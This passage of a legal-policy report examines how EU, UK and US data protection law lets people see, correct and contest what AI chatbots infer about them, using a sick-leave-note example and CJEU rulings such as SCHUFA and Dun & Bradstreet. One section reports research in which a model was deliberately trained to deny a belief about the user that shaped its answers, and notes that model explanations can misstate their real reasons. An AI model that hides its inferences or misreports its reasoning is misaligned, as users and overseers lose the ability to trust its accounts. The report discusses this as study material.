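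A duty like this conflicts with rules that limit inference about health. Most US state privacy laws avoid the conflict by exempting whatever a company must do to comply with other laws. The GDPR also accepts a legal obligation as a ground for processing personal data, but only if EU or member state law imposes it. A company that scans messages because New York law requires it therefore cannot rely on that obligation to scan the messages of a user in Berlin.

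Legislators could resolve the conflict by making the permitted response depend on how reliable the detector is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among a million users, a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk. It would also flag 9,985 others, so nearly nine out of ten alerts would be false. That is tolerable if an alert produces a helpline number, but not if it produces a call to the user's mother or a permanent entry in a profile.

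An EU law could therefore authorise a chatbot to detect explicit statements and respond within the conversation, while prohibiting the company from storing the result or using it for anything else. California's reporting duty shows that a regulator can check whether a system works from totals alone. Measuring dependence is harder to reconcile with such a law because it requires keeping a record over time. Many services could limit the harm more simply by reminding every user to take a break, which requires no inference.

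### Is freedom of thought an absolute limit?

Some human rights lawyers argue that a stronger rule already exists. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, as do the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. States may restrict how people manifest their beliefs, for example to protect public safety, but the UN Human Rights Committee confirmed in 1993 that the Covenant permits no limitations on freedom of thought itself and that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts. If inferring someone's thoughts interferes with this right, no security or business interest could justify it.

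Whether AI inference interferes with freedom of thought is disputed. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed in 2021 that the right protects people from having to reveal their thoughts, being punished for them or having them impermissibly altered. Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, argues in *Freedom to Think* (2022) that profiling people's inner lives from their online behaviour threatens all three protections.

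The main objection to an absolute right against inference is that it would make even Tim's guess about Jones's politics, in Mainz's example, a human rights violation. An inferred score is also not the thought itself, and often misrepresents it. But accuracy does not seem essential to the harm. EU asylum law protects people whose persecutors wrongly believe they hold a certain opinion, which makes sense because the punishment is the same whether or not the belief is correct.

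The case law is of limited help. In Alexandridis v Greece (2008), a lawyer taking his oath of office had to disclose that he was not an Orthodox Christian to avoid a religious oath. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his freedom of religion, and held that people must not have to act in a way that lets others conclude what they believe. That freedom therefore covers inference, but the court treated this protection as part of the freedom to manifest religion, which states can limit. The case also involved compulsion by a state, whereas a chatbot user writes voluntarily.

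On the most defensible reading, the absolute right prohibits compelling people to reveal their thoughts, punishing them for thoughts they hold or seem to hold, and manipulating them in ways that bypass their thinking. Covert inference comes close to compelled disclosure when it extracts something the person was trying to withhold. Horiuchi's presumptive bans similarly focus on practices that are hidden or that people cannot refuse. On this reading, the absolute right does not prohibit ordinary guesses or mood diaries that people choose to keep.

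On this reading, waiver is less of a problem than it first appears. "Absolute" means that nobody else's interests can outweigh the right, and the person remains free to share her thoughts. A woman who asks an app to track her mood is exercising her freedom, much as she would by confiding in a friend, and she can stop. Agreeing in advance to manipulation is different because the manipulation may affect her ability to change her mind. Agreeing because her employer expects it is also different because that is a form of compulsion.

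These treaties bind states, so the woman could not sue her employer directly under them. The right to freedom of thought could still affect her case through the way courts interpret other laws. The European Commission lists it among the rights behind the AI Act's bans, which could give a court a reason to decide that the workplace ban covers her written messages as well as her voice.

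## What can a person find out about the profile held on them?

The woman with the sick-leave note can't do anything about the entry on work pressure until she knows it exists. Under the GDPR, the company has to tell her some things without being asked, and she can ask for the rest.

### Notice, access and portability

The duty to inform depends on where the data came from. Article 13 covers data that a company collects from the person, such as her messages, and Article 14 covers data that it obtains in another way. The CJEU held in Másdi (2024) that Article 14 includes data a controller generates itself, so it covers the entry even though nobody gave it to the company.

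This helps her, because Article 14 requires the company to name the categories of data it holds, which Article 13 does not. The company must also tell her its purposes, its legal ground and who receives the data. It must do so within a month, and no later than its first communication with her if it uses the data to communicate with her. A chatbot does little except communicate, so she should arguably have the notice by the first reply that the entry affects.

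But the company can give only a category in the notice, such as "inferences about your wellbeing at work", without revealing what it concluded about her. To find that out, she needs to use her right of access under Article 15, which entitles her to a copy of her data, normally free and within a month. She can also ask who has received the entry, and the CJEU held in 2023 that the company must generally name the actual recipients.

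Until recently, it was uncertain whether these rights covered inferences. *Tell me something new* (Custers and Vrabec, 2024) points out that most of the rights fit data people supplied, which they already know, while a company's conclusions about them are new to them and probably more interesting. It also warns that access to such conclusions could conflict with trade secrets and other people's privacy. The EDPB's guidelines on access list inferred data, including credit scores and the results of health assessments. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU treated a company's credit profile of a customer as something the customer could obtain through access. A chatbot company therefore cannot answer a user's access request with only her own messages, or just point her to the memory page if it holds more than the page shows.

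The right to data portability in Article 20 is narrower. It lets people take their data to another service in a machine-readable format, but only data they "provided" to the controller. EU regulators read this to include data a service observes, such as activity logs or the heart rate from a fitness tracker, but not what the service infers from them. She could move her messages to a rival chatbot under Article 20, but she would have to get the entry through an access request and transfer it herself. Excluding inferences protects the company's analytical work, and it may also help her, since a new chatbot that imported the old one's guesses would start with the same mistakes.

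### The ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too poor. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the score. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected it from saying more, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to make the company comply. The city declined because it thought the company had explained enough, although the company had added nothing since it lost.

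The explanation CK had received was hard to believe. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. The Vienna court that heard her next challenge appointed an expert, who concluded that she should receive the data used about her, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also said she should get a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires all this.

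The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that a person subject to an automated decision has "a genuine right to an explanation". However complex the system, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form the person can understand, so that she knows which of her data it used. A formula or an account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. The CJEU suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. It also held that if the profile used for the decision differed from the one the company had shown her, she could obtain the real one through her right of access, and the company would have to explain the difference.

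The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information whenever access would compromise a trade secret. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation contains other people's data. A chatbot company could probably keep its full prompts from the woman in this way, but it would struggle to argue that a sentence about her feelings is a trade secret.

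The judgment gives people less help in checking whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had worried that a company could give a false one. CK can verify the data about herself, but the judgment does not entitle her to the list of other people's scores, and she may have to rely on an official to examine it. After winning in 2019, she also waited more than five years to learn what information she was entitled to.

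The GDPR guarantees the right to an explanation only for decisions under Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A chatbot replying more gently because it infers that a user is upset is not such a decision. A score that an employer obtains from another company might qualify, because the CJEU held in SCHUFA (2023) that producing a score is itself an Article 22 decision if the recipient draws strongly on it.

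Language models make it harder to establish which principles a system "actually applied". An expert can read the weights in a credit formula, but the reasons a general user model gives in English may not be what produced its conclusion. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the order of the answer options in a model's examples could sway its answers without being mentioned in its explanations. The company could test its explanation by running the system repeatedly with and without the sentence about the client handoff. If the entry appeared in nine out of ten runs with the sentence and one out of ten without it, the company could fairly tell her that the sentence mattered.

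### When a company may refuse

A man living in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany, and 13 days later asked for access to his data. The optician refused, citing reports that he routinely signed up for newsletters, requested access and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal.

According to the court's press release, *A request for access to one's own personal data* (2026), the CJEU held on 19 March that even a person's first request for access to their data can be excessive. The company must show that the person made the request only to create the conditions for a compensation claim, and not to learn about the processing or check that it was lawful. A public record of many similar requests and claims can count as evidence. According to the same press release, people seeking compensation must prove actual damage,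 which can include uncertainty about what has happened to their data. They get nothing if their own conduct was the main cause of the damage.

Covington's *EU Court Defines Limits to the GDPR Right of Access* (2026) explains that an access request can be excessive either because of its nature or because of the number of requests. But the test is hard for a company to meet. A chatbot user who has written hundreds of messages and wants to know what the system inferred from them is using the right for its central purpose.

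The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would make it easier for companies to refuse access requests. They could refuse or charge for requests from people who abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data", and would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus a victory for technology or commerciality* lists this among the main changes to the GDPR. The wording could cover someone who wants evidence for a lawsuit, which current law allows. In 2023 the CJEU held that a patient could have a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them to sue the dentist.

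Workers have the most to lose from this change. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Omnibus would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. It also notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights. If the woman's employer held the profile and gave her client to a colleague, she would want to see the entry partly to protect her data and partly to dispute losing the client. The company could call the second purpose an abuse of her right to access the data.

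The clause is still under negotiation, so the test in Brillen Rottler continues to apply. The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22, which the right to an explanation depends on. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal of that change from an early Council compromise.

### The AI Act and California

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation, even when the decision is not fully automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

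This would cover a manager who reads a stress score and then personally decides who gets the client, if the system counts as high-risk. Software intended to allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits counts as high-risk, but a chatbot intended for editing emails generally does not, even if a manager looks at its profiles.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is outside the chapter that the July 2026 amendments postponed. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk are in that chapter and now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, a person probably could not rely on the Article 86 right with confidence for any system.

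California's right to know is simpler for someone who only wants to see what was inferred. A business usually has 45 days to disclose the inferences in its profile. Under the attorney general's opinion, these include inferences drawn from public information. The business does not have to reveal its algorithm, but if it withholds an inference as a trade secret, it must prove that the inference is one. From January 2027, state regulations also require businesses that use automated technology in place of human judgement for significant decisions, such as hiring, to explain the logic and the person's outcome on request.

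### Guesses that the system never stores

All of these rights work best when the company has stored a record. A chatbot's memory page lists stored statements, but the model also makes inferences about the user while it writes an answer. It may tailor an explanation to a teenager without recording that the user seems young. The company has no record of that inference to give the user, and recital 64 of the GDPR discourages it from keeping personal data just to be able to answer requests.

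Asking a chatbot what it has inferred about the user is unreliable. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to answer as if it knew that the user was a woman, but to deny knowing this when asked. The experiment shows that a model's answers can depend on a belief about the user that the model denies holding. It does not show that commercial chatbots hide things, because the researchers deliberately trained the denial.

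Researchers can instead look inside the model. At each of its layers, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. In 2024 Chen and colleagues, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, searched the activations of an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They first had language models play users with known attributes, because few real conversations come with such labels. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict each attribute from the activations. A simple probe computes

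*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)),

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* a list of weights learned from the labelled conversations, *b* a constant, and *p* the probability that the user has the attribute. If *w*·*x* + *b* comes to 1.27, *p* is 78%. That figure has a better basis than the 78% on the woman's entry, because researchers can compare a probe's outputs with the known labels.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but the model might not use it. Chen and colleagues therefore shifted the model's activations towards a different kind of user, and its answers changed too. Their dashboard, TalkTuner, showed the four estimates of the user beside the chat and let people change them. In a small study, participants liked seeing the estimates and used them to find biased answers.

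TalkTuner could display only attributes that somebody had trained a probe to detect. Its training conversations came from models playing types of people, so a probe may have learned the stereotype. More recent tools accept open questions. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), by Huang, Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce, describes one such tool. One part compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another uses the list to answer questions in plain English. The tool could accurately reveal what a model had registered about its user.

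Open questions bring a new problem because activations also carry the text itself. A capable decoder that reads "fever" and "handoff tonight" might infer that the woman feels under pressure even if the chatbot had not. The company would then have made a new sensitive inference about her while trying to report the chatbot's. Shifting the activations, as Chen and colleagues did, is one way to check whether the chatbot made the inference, but it takes much more work than asking a question.

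Outsiders cannot do any of this with a closed model because they don't have access to its activations. The company can, even if it didn't save them. If it still has the conversation and the same version of the model, it can run the text through again and get very nearly the same numbers. The GDPR probably doesn't require it to do so, since the right of access covers data that a company holds, not data it could recreate.

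### A disclosure about the sick-leave note

For the stored entry, a useful answer to the woman's request could look like this:

> **May Feel Work Pressure While Sick**
>
> **You did not tell us this.** Our system guessed it from your request for help with a sick-leave note, mainly because you offered to send the client handoff that night. When we removed that sentence, the system usually did not make this guess.
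>
> **Confidence: 78%.** This is the system's own rating. We have not measured how often guesses rated 78% are right.
>
> **Used for:** a gentler tone in four replies (see them). **Shared with:** nobody. **Deleted on:** 30 April.
>
> **This is wrong** | **Delete it** | **Stop making guesses like this**

The first paragraph explains the result in the way the CJEU described, including what would have changed it, although the law guarantees such an explanation only for significant automated decisions. The list of replies matters because an entry that seems harmless may have changed the advice she got. A company whose system links each conclusion to the messages behind it, as a general user model does, could produce most of this automatically. The buttons let her use the right to contest, which the explanation is meant to support.

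A company could add a live display like TalkTuner's to show users the guesses about them that the system never stored, but it should be careful about displaying moods. To train a probe for work stress, it would need conversations from people who had said how stressed they were. If it used conversations role-played by a language model, the display might show only that a user writes the way the model portrays a stressed employee.

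## How can a person contest an inferred profile?

The GDPR gives the woman with the sick-leave note five ways to challenge what a company has concluded about her. She can ask it to correct the entry, add a statement of her own, object to the processing, demand deletion, or contest an important decision that software made without a human. Each starts with a free request, which she can send electronically. The company has to answer within a month and give reasons if it refuses, according to recital 59 of the GDPR, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*. The five options differ in when she can use them and in who has to prove what.

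### Correcting an opinion or a probability

Article 16 of the GDPR requires a controller to correct inaccurate personal data. This is easy when someone can look up the answer. If a system guesses that an engineer earns $180,000 to $250,000, the engineer can check the guess against a payslip. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) contrasts verifiable inferences like this one with subjective labels, such as "high-risk borrower", and predictions, such as that someone will apply for a mortgage within two years. Nobody can check a prediction when it is made, and a subjective label may never have a right answer.

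The CJEU faced a similar problem in Nowak, since a candidate might want to correct the wrong answers in a failed exam script. It held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A script is meant to show what the candidate knew on the day, so wrong answers do not make it inaccurate in the legal sense. It would be inaccurate if the institute had mixed it up with someone else's or lost part of it, or if the written comments did not record what the examiner really thought.

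A chatbot company could use this to defend the entry "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick", arguing that it accurately records what the model concluded. The woman could then correct a mix-up, such as messages her sister had typed on her account, but not the conclusion itself. She could answer that the company, unlike an examiner writing a comment, keeps the entry to adapt the chatbot's replies to how she feels, so the entry fails at its purpose if she feels no pressure. Her argument is stronger where a system treats the entry as a fact about her, but Nowak is compatible with both arguments.

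Wachter and Mittelstadt expected the company to win. They read the CJEU as saying that data protection law covers the information used in an assessment, but that challenges to the assessment itself belong in other procedures, such as an examination appeal. On that reading, she could not have an inference corrected even if it were objectively wrong. Silva Gomes (2025) is more hopeful, arguing in *Data subject rights in the era of AI* that the right to correction could become a key way to challenge AI inferences if regulators and courts interpret it clearly and consistently.

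Inferences stated as probabilities are even harder to contest. The entry contains the word "may" and a confidence of 78%. If the woman felt no pressure, that would not disprove the figure, because a system with perfectly reliable ratings would still be wrong about 22 of every 100 such entries. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, discussed a similar case in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), where a surgery's computer puts a patient in a group likely to get heart disease. The profile is not necessarily inaccurate if he never gets it, because it only describes a statistical likelihood.

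She could still contest the 78% figure. If the company's own tests showed that entries with that rating were right only half the time, the figure would be wrong regardless of what she actually felt. But only the company would have those results, if anyone had run the tests.

### What proof the company may ask for

Article 16 does not specify who must prove that data are wrong. The CJEU addressed this question in Deldits. Specialists in psychiatry and gynaecology had certified that VP, an Iranian national who was born female, had a male gender identity. Hungary granted VP refugee status on that basis in 2014 but then registered VP as female, according to the court's press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025).

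In *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), the CJEU ruled that an authority that keeps a public register must correct a person's gender identity if the entry is inaccurate. The authority may ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence that may reasonably be required", but never for evidence of surgery. In this case, VP had asked for a correction, and the Hungarian authorities wanted proof of gender reassignment surgery. The paragraphs reproduced in *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), give two reasons for rejecting that requirement. Member states can restrict the right to correction only through legislation, and Hungary had only an administrative practice. The practice also undermined the essence of the rights to personal integrity and private life.

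Deldits follows Nowak in judging accuracy by the purpose for which the data were collected. The CJEU indicated that if Hungary collected the entry to identify VP, the entry should refer to the gender VP lived in. EU Law Analysis (2026) reports a later Hungarian case in which a woman whose birth record lists her as male asked for a change to the national address register. She relied on Deldits and argued that the register records "sex" and not "sex at birth".

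The ruling should help people who want to correct conclusions about their minds. Before removing an entry that she may be depressed, the company might reasonably ask the woman to explain what it got wrong, but it could hardly insist on a psychiatric assessment. The comparison isn't exact, because Deldits concerned a state authority and surgery, but the rule that only reasonable evidence can be required comes from Article 16, which binds companies too. Silva Gomes adds, citing the advocate general's opinion in the case, that the person does not have to show that the error harmed her.

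### Adding a statement

Article 16 also lets a person complete incomplete data, "including by means of providing a supplementary statement". Silva Gomes would apply this to information that is correct but misleading, such as a record that someone faced proceedings over a debt, with no mention that the debt turned out to be somebody else's. Similarly, the woman in the sick-leave note did offer to send the client handoff that night, but perhaps only because she had already finished it. She could add that explanation without having to show that the entry is false. The patient in the heart disease example could likewise add the results of a better test.

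Custers and Vrabec suggest that if a person adds a statement to their data, the database could hold both the company's view and the person's. But it is unclear who decides whether data are incomplete, and a company may reply that the missing detail is irrelevant to its purpose. Silva Gomes also objects that a statement does not give people control over the data. The GDPR does not require a system to take the statement into account, though a general user model could do this quite easily if the company entered the statement as a new observation.

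Two other articles make correction more useful. Under Article 18, the woman can require the company to stop using the disputed entry while it checks its accuracy. Under Article 19, a company that corrects or deletes data must tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

### Objection and erasure

A person may want a company to stop profiling her even if the profile is accurate. If the company relies on its legitimate interests, she can object under Article 21 of the GDPR on grounds relating to her particular situation. If the profiling is for direct marketing, she needs no grounds and the objection always succeeds. If the company relies on her consent, she can withdraw it instead. If it relies on a contract with her, Article 21 does not apply.

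When a person objects to a company's use of their data, the company has to justify continuing. The leading judgment, *SCHUFA Holding (Discharge from remaining debts)* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that kept records for three years showing that people had been released from their remaining debts after insolvency, although the public register deleted them after six months. The CJEU held that SCHUFA had to delete its copies at six months too. According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), people could object even if a court found the storage lawful during those six months, and SCHUFA would then have to delete the data unless it demonstrated overriding legitimate grounds.

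This partly addresses a concern Wachter and Mittelstadt raised in 2019. They noted that it was unclear what counted as a "compelling" ground, and that under one commentary's reading, a company could refuse to delete data it needed for the "technical development" of its app. The CJEU still hasn't defined the term, but a company now has to do more than assert such a need.

Article 17 lets a person demand erasure when the company no longer needs the data, when she has withdrawn consent and no other legal ground remains, when her objection has succeeded, or when the processing was unlawful. Some scholars doubted that erasure covers inferences, and one argued that the money a company spends on producing them should outweigh the request. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that this would leave the right with little effect, since nearly all commercial processing costs money. In Nowak, the CJEU also accepted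 that a candidate might be able to have both the answers and the examiner's comments destroyed once nobody could challenge the result, which suggests that erasure can cover inferences.

The woman's best ground for erasure is probably that the entry is unlawful. If the company can't prove that she gave explicit consent to an entry that reveals her illness, it must erase the entry, even if the entry is accurate.

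Erasing an inferred entry leaves the messages it came from, so an AI system's background process can reread them the next night and reach the same conclusion. An objection covers future processing as well as the stored entry, so a person should request erasure and also object.

### Contesting a decision by software alone

The fifth route, under Article 22, is the only one that requires a human to review the outcome. In its judgment on SCHUFA's credit scores, the CJEU (2023) confirmed that the article applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

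Such decisions are banned in principle, whether or not anyone complains. A controller may make them only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses special-category data, the controller needs explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest.

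The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and, in broad terms, how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that only its customers made decisions.

The CJEU rejected this. It held that calculating the score was itself a decision, because the lenders drew strongly on it and a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise the agency would have no duty to tell OQ how it had produced the score, and the bank that refused the loan usually would not know.

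The same reasoning could cover a company that sells personality scores to employers. Suppose 200 applicants score below the company's cut-off. If the employer rejects 196 of them, the score plays a determining role. If the employer rejects 110 after interviewing everyone, the score probably doesn't. A manager's sign-off on each rejection does not change the first result, because the Article 29 Working Party requires that the human have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. Applicants rarely have these figures and would need a regulator or a court to obtain them.

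### Two inferences on every route

No decision is based on the sick-leave entry, unlike the score that labelled a job applicant "emotionally unstable". This example assumes that a vendor produced the score from the applicant's old posts and sold it to the employer, who used it to reject the applicant.

| Route | The sick-leave entry | The employer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Covers wrong inputs and mix-ups. The company can argue that the guess is an accurate record of what the model concluded. | The same, but the vendor must also pass any correction on to the employer. |
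| Statement | She can add that she had finished the handoff. The system may ignore it. | Useful only if it arrives before the employer decides. |
| Objection | Open if the company relies on legitimate interests. It must then show compelling grounds. | Open on the same condition, against both vendor and employer. |
| Erasure | Strong, because the entry reveals illness and needs explicit consent. | Strong if the score reveals a mental illness. The employer may keep a copy to defend itself against a legal claim. |
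| Contest | Closed, because nothing significant follows from the entry. | Open if the employer largely followed the score. |

The applicant could have a good case under Article 22, because neither the vendor nor the employer could easily justify the decision. Applicants can rarely refuse consent freely, and a personality score is hardly necessary for a contract when the employer could hold an interview.

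The woman can probably get her entry deleted, but only because its title mentions that she was sick. Without that detail, the company could try to rely on legitimate interests. If she objected, it would have to defend its need for the entry, but no one would have to check whether the inference was sound. The gap in the GDPR is that a human has to review a conclusion about someone's mind only after software has used it to make a serious decision about them. By then, the chatbot may have been adjusting its advice to her for a year.

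A person who can contest a decision may still not get it changed. Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that a right to contest needs a standard that the decision can violate. An employer is generally free to prefer calm people, so a reviewer could simply confirm the rejection. The applicant needs a separate rule that the rejection breaks, and EU discrimination law provides one if the label amounts to treating them as disabled. The applicant would have to show facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer would then have to disprove it.

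The SCHUFA judgment weakens the argument a little, because it finds a standard in data protection law for how conclusions are reached. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must require appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors.

### When the company refuses

A person whose request fails can complain to the data protection authority, sue the company, or do both at once. The authority must handle the complaint with due diligence. A court can review the authority's decision in full, on both the facts and the law, but it cannot simply replace the authority's choice of remedy with its own.

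Contesting a profile can take years. OQ complained in October 2018, the authority rejected the complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The German court still had to decide whether national law authorised the scoring, and by that stage SCHUFA said it had already erased the score.

Compensation is possible. *Signposts From Luxembourg* (Finlay, 2026) explains that in Quirin Privatbank (2025), the CJEU held that emotional harm such as fear or annoyance can count as damage. In that case, a bank employee had sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to the wrong person. The court also held that the GDPR does not itself entitle people to a court order against future unlawful processing if they have not asked for erasure, although national law may. This is another reason for the woman to ask for deletion as well as objecting.

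### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right to deal with the gap. Before using "high-risk" inferences at scale, a controller would have to justify them by explaining:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for drawing the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

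People could then challenge unreasonable inferences. The words "at scale" leave developers free to experiment, since they need to run a system to find out how reliable it is. The right would also cover inferences a company received from someone else, such as the vendor's score.

For the sick-leave entry, the chatbot company would have to explain why it is fair to draw conclusions about someone's working life from a request for help with a note, why it needs to know about stress to edit emails, and how often its guesses are right. No company has to answer the last question today. The demand for an acceptable basis also covers accurate inferences, which a right to correction can't. A perfectly reliable stress detector could still fail to meet that demand because people would not accept it reading their sick notes.

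Whether the right would cover her entry depends on how "high risk" is defined. Wachter and Mittelstadt offer two conditions. The first is that the inference invades privacy or damages reputation, or is likely to. The second is that it is hard to verify but used in important decisions. They start from the position that either condition is enough, in which case her entry qualifies as an invasion of privacy. They also mention a stricter version that requires both. Her entry would not meet that version because it isn't used in any decision, and the gap would remain.

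"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" lists trade secrets, intellectual property, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business as obstacles to such a right. Trade secrets look like a smaller obstacle since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which lets an authority or court inspect the material. Freedom of expression matters more when the inference is a person's opinion than when a company generates millions of inferences. The right would also require the CJEU or legislators to widen the purpose of data protection law.

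To prove that it can accurately infer stress from users' writing, a company needs to know how stressed those users really are. It would have to ask them or buy health records, and so collect more sensitive data than it already had. Testing on paid volunteers would avoid most of this extra collection, but volunteers may not write like people under real stress.

The requirement that inferences be "reasonable" could also become a formality. Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that controllers should not judge proportionality alone, and they suggest adding the justification to the data protection impact assessment if there is enough outside review. That review is important because controllers already write those assessments themselves. With real review, the proposal would help the woman more than any of the five existing routes, because the company would have to defend the inference before she had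 heard of it.

### What makes a challenge work

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) compares existing ways of disputing decisions by how precisely the law sets out the procedure and whether it also gives people a substantive right that they can win on. Article 22 of the GDPR does poorly on both, because it grants a right to contest but leaves the steps, deadlines and grounds largely to the company.

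The US Fair Credit Billing Act, which covers mistakes on credit card bills, is a contrasting example. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the matter within two billing cycles, and at most 90 days. Until then, it may not try to collect the disputed amount. The statute also defines a billing error, so both sides know what they are arguing about. Stress is harder to define than a double charge, but a legislator could adopt similar deadlines and a similar freeze during disputes without defining stress.

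In *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), Alfrink and colleagues collect features that make a system open to dispute, including explanations, interactive controls, requests for human review, and tools that outsiders can use to examine it. They also want developers to keep learning from disputes after release. For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), the same group showed 17 civil servants who worked with AI a film of an imagined city vehicle that residents could challenge. The interviews suggested that cities would need to expand their capacity to develop and run such systems responsibly. A company that adds a "This is wrong" button also needs someone to read what people send.

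If the woman presses that button beside her entry, a procedure that follows both the law and this research could run like this:

1. The system stops using the entry at once, as Article 18 allows her to demand.
2. She can write a sentence of explanation, but does not have to.
3. The company deletes the entry unless it has a reason to keep it. If it does, a person with the authority to overrule the system reviews it.
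4. She gets an answer with reasons within a month, and anyone who received the entry gets the correction.
5. The system keeps a block on similar guesses, so that it does not produce the entry again from the same messages.

Almost every dispute over a chatbot's inferences should end at the third step, without a reviewer, because the company loses very little by deleting a guess about a user's mood. A dispute over an employer's score needs the full procedure because the applicant wants the job as well as a corrected file. The chatbot company should also count disputes. If 4,000 users reject entries about work pressure, the prompt that produces those entries is probably at fault.

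### The UK, California and Colorado

The UK dropped the general ban when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. An organisation may now let software make significant decisions on most legal grounds, including its legitimate interests. It must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rule still applies to special-category data. An employer in London could therefore defend an automated rejection based on "emotionally unstable" more easily than one in Berlin, unless the label reveals something about health. The test in the UK act is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. UK courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it, so it is less certain that the vendor would also be responsible.

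California lets people opt out of some automated decisions. Its regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the main duties. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education or health care. They don't apply if a human who knows how to interpret the output also considers other relevant information and can change the decision. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the result. It also doesn't have to offer one for some hiring tools that assess only a person's ability to do the job, if they work as intended and do not discriminate.

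California also gives consumers a right to correct inaccurate information, including inferences in a profile. Its rule on proof is more generous than the GDPR's in one respect, because the consumer's word may be enough if the business was not the source of the information and has no documents to support it. If the business refuses to correct health information, the consumer can add a statement of up to 250 words on each disputed item.

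Under the regulations for Colorado's privacy act, a company can refuse a person's request to opt out of profiling if a human meaningfully considered the data and had the power to change the outcome, but not if someone merely glanced at it. The opt-out would help someone a landlord had scored, but not a job applicant, because the act excludes applicants. Colorado's 2024 AI law would cover employment as well as other areas, and would let people correct the data behind an adverse decision and appeal to a human. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and tried several times to rewrite it, so the privacy act is the more stable guide.

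### The dispute over Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have loosened Article 22 by letting an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Job applicants would have lost their best argument, that the employer could hold an interview instead.

The Commission presented the change as a clarification, while AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes it as a move away from the general ban. AK Europa's description seems right for recruitment, because hiring always leads to a contract. Employers could therefore claim the exception for nearly any automated rejection, and applicants would have only the right to contest it afterwards. Companies do have a fair complaint that "necessary" is hard to apply, since a human could in theory make almost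 any decision.

The early Council compromise that dropped this change would still let companies refuse requests made with an "abusive intention". According to EDRi, this would affect all the rights in Articles 15 to 22, including access, correction, erasure and objection. EDRi wants the law to require clear evidence of abuse and a documented refusal that regulators can review.

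## When the person and the system disagree, whose account should count?

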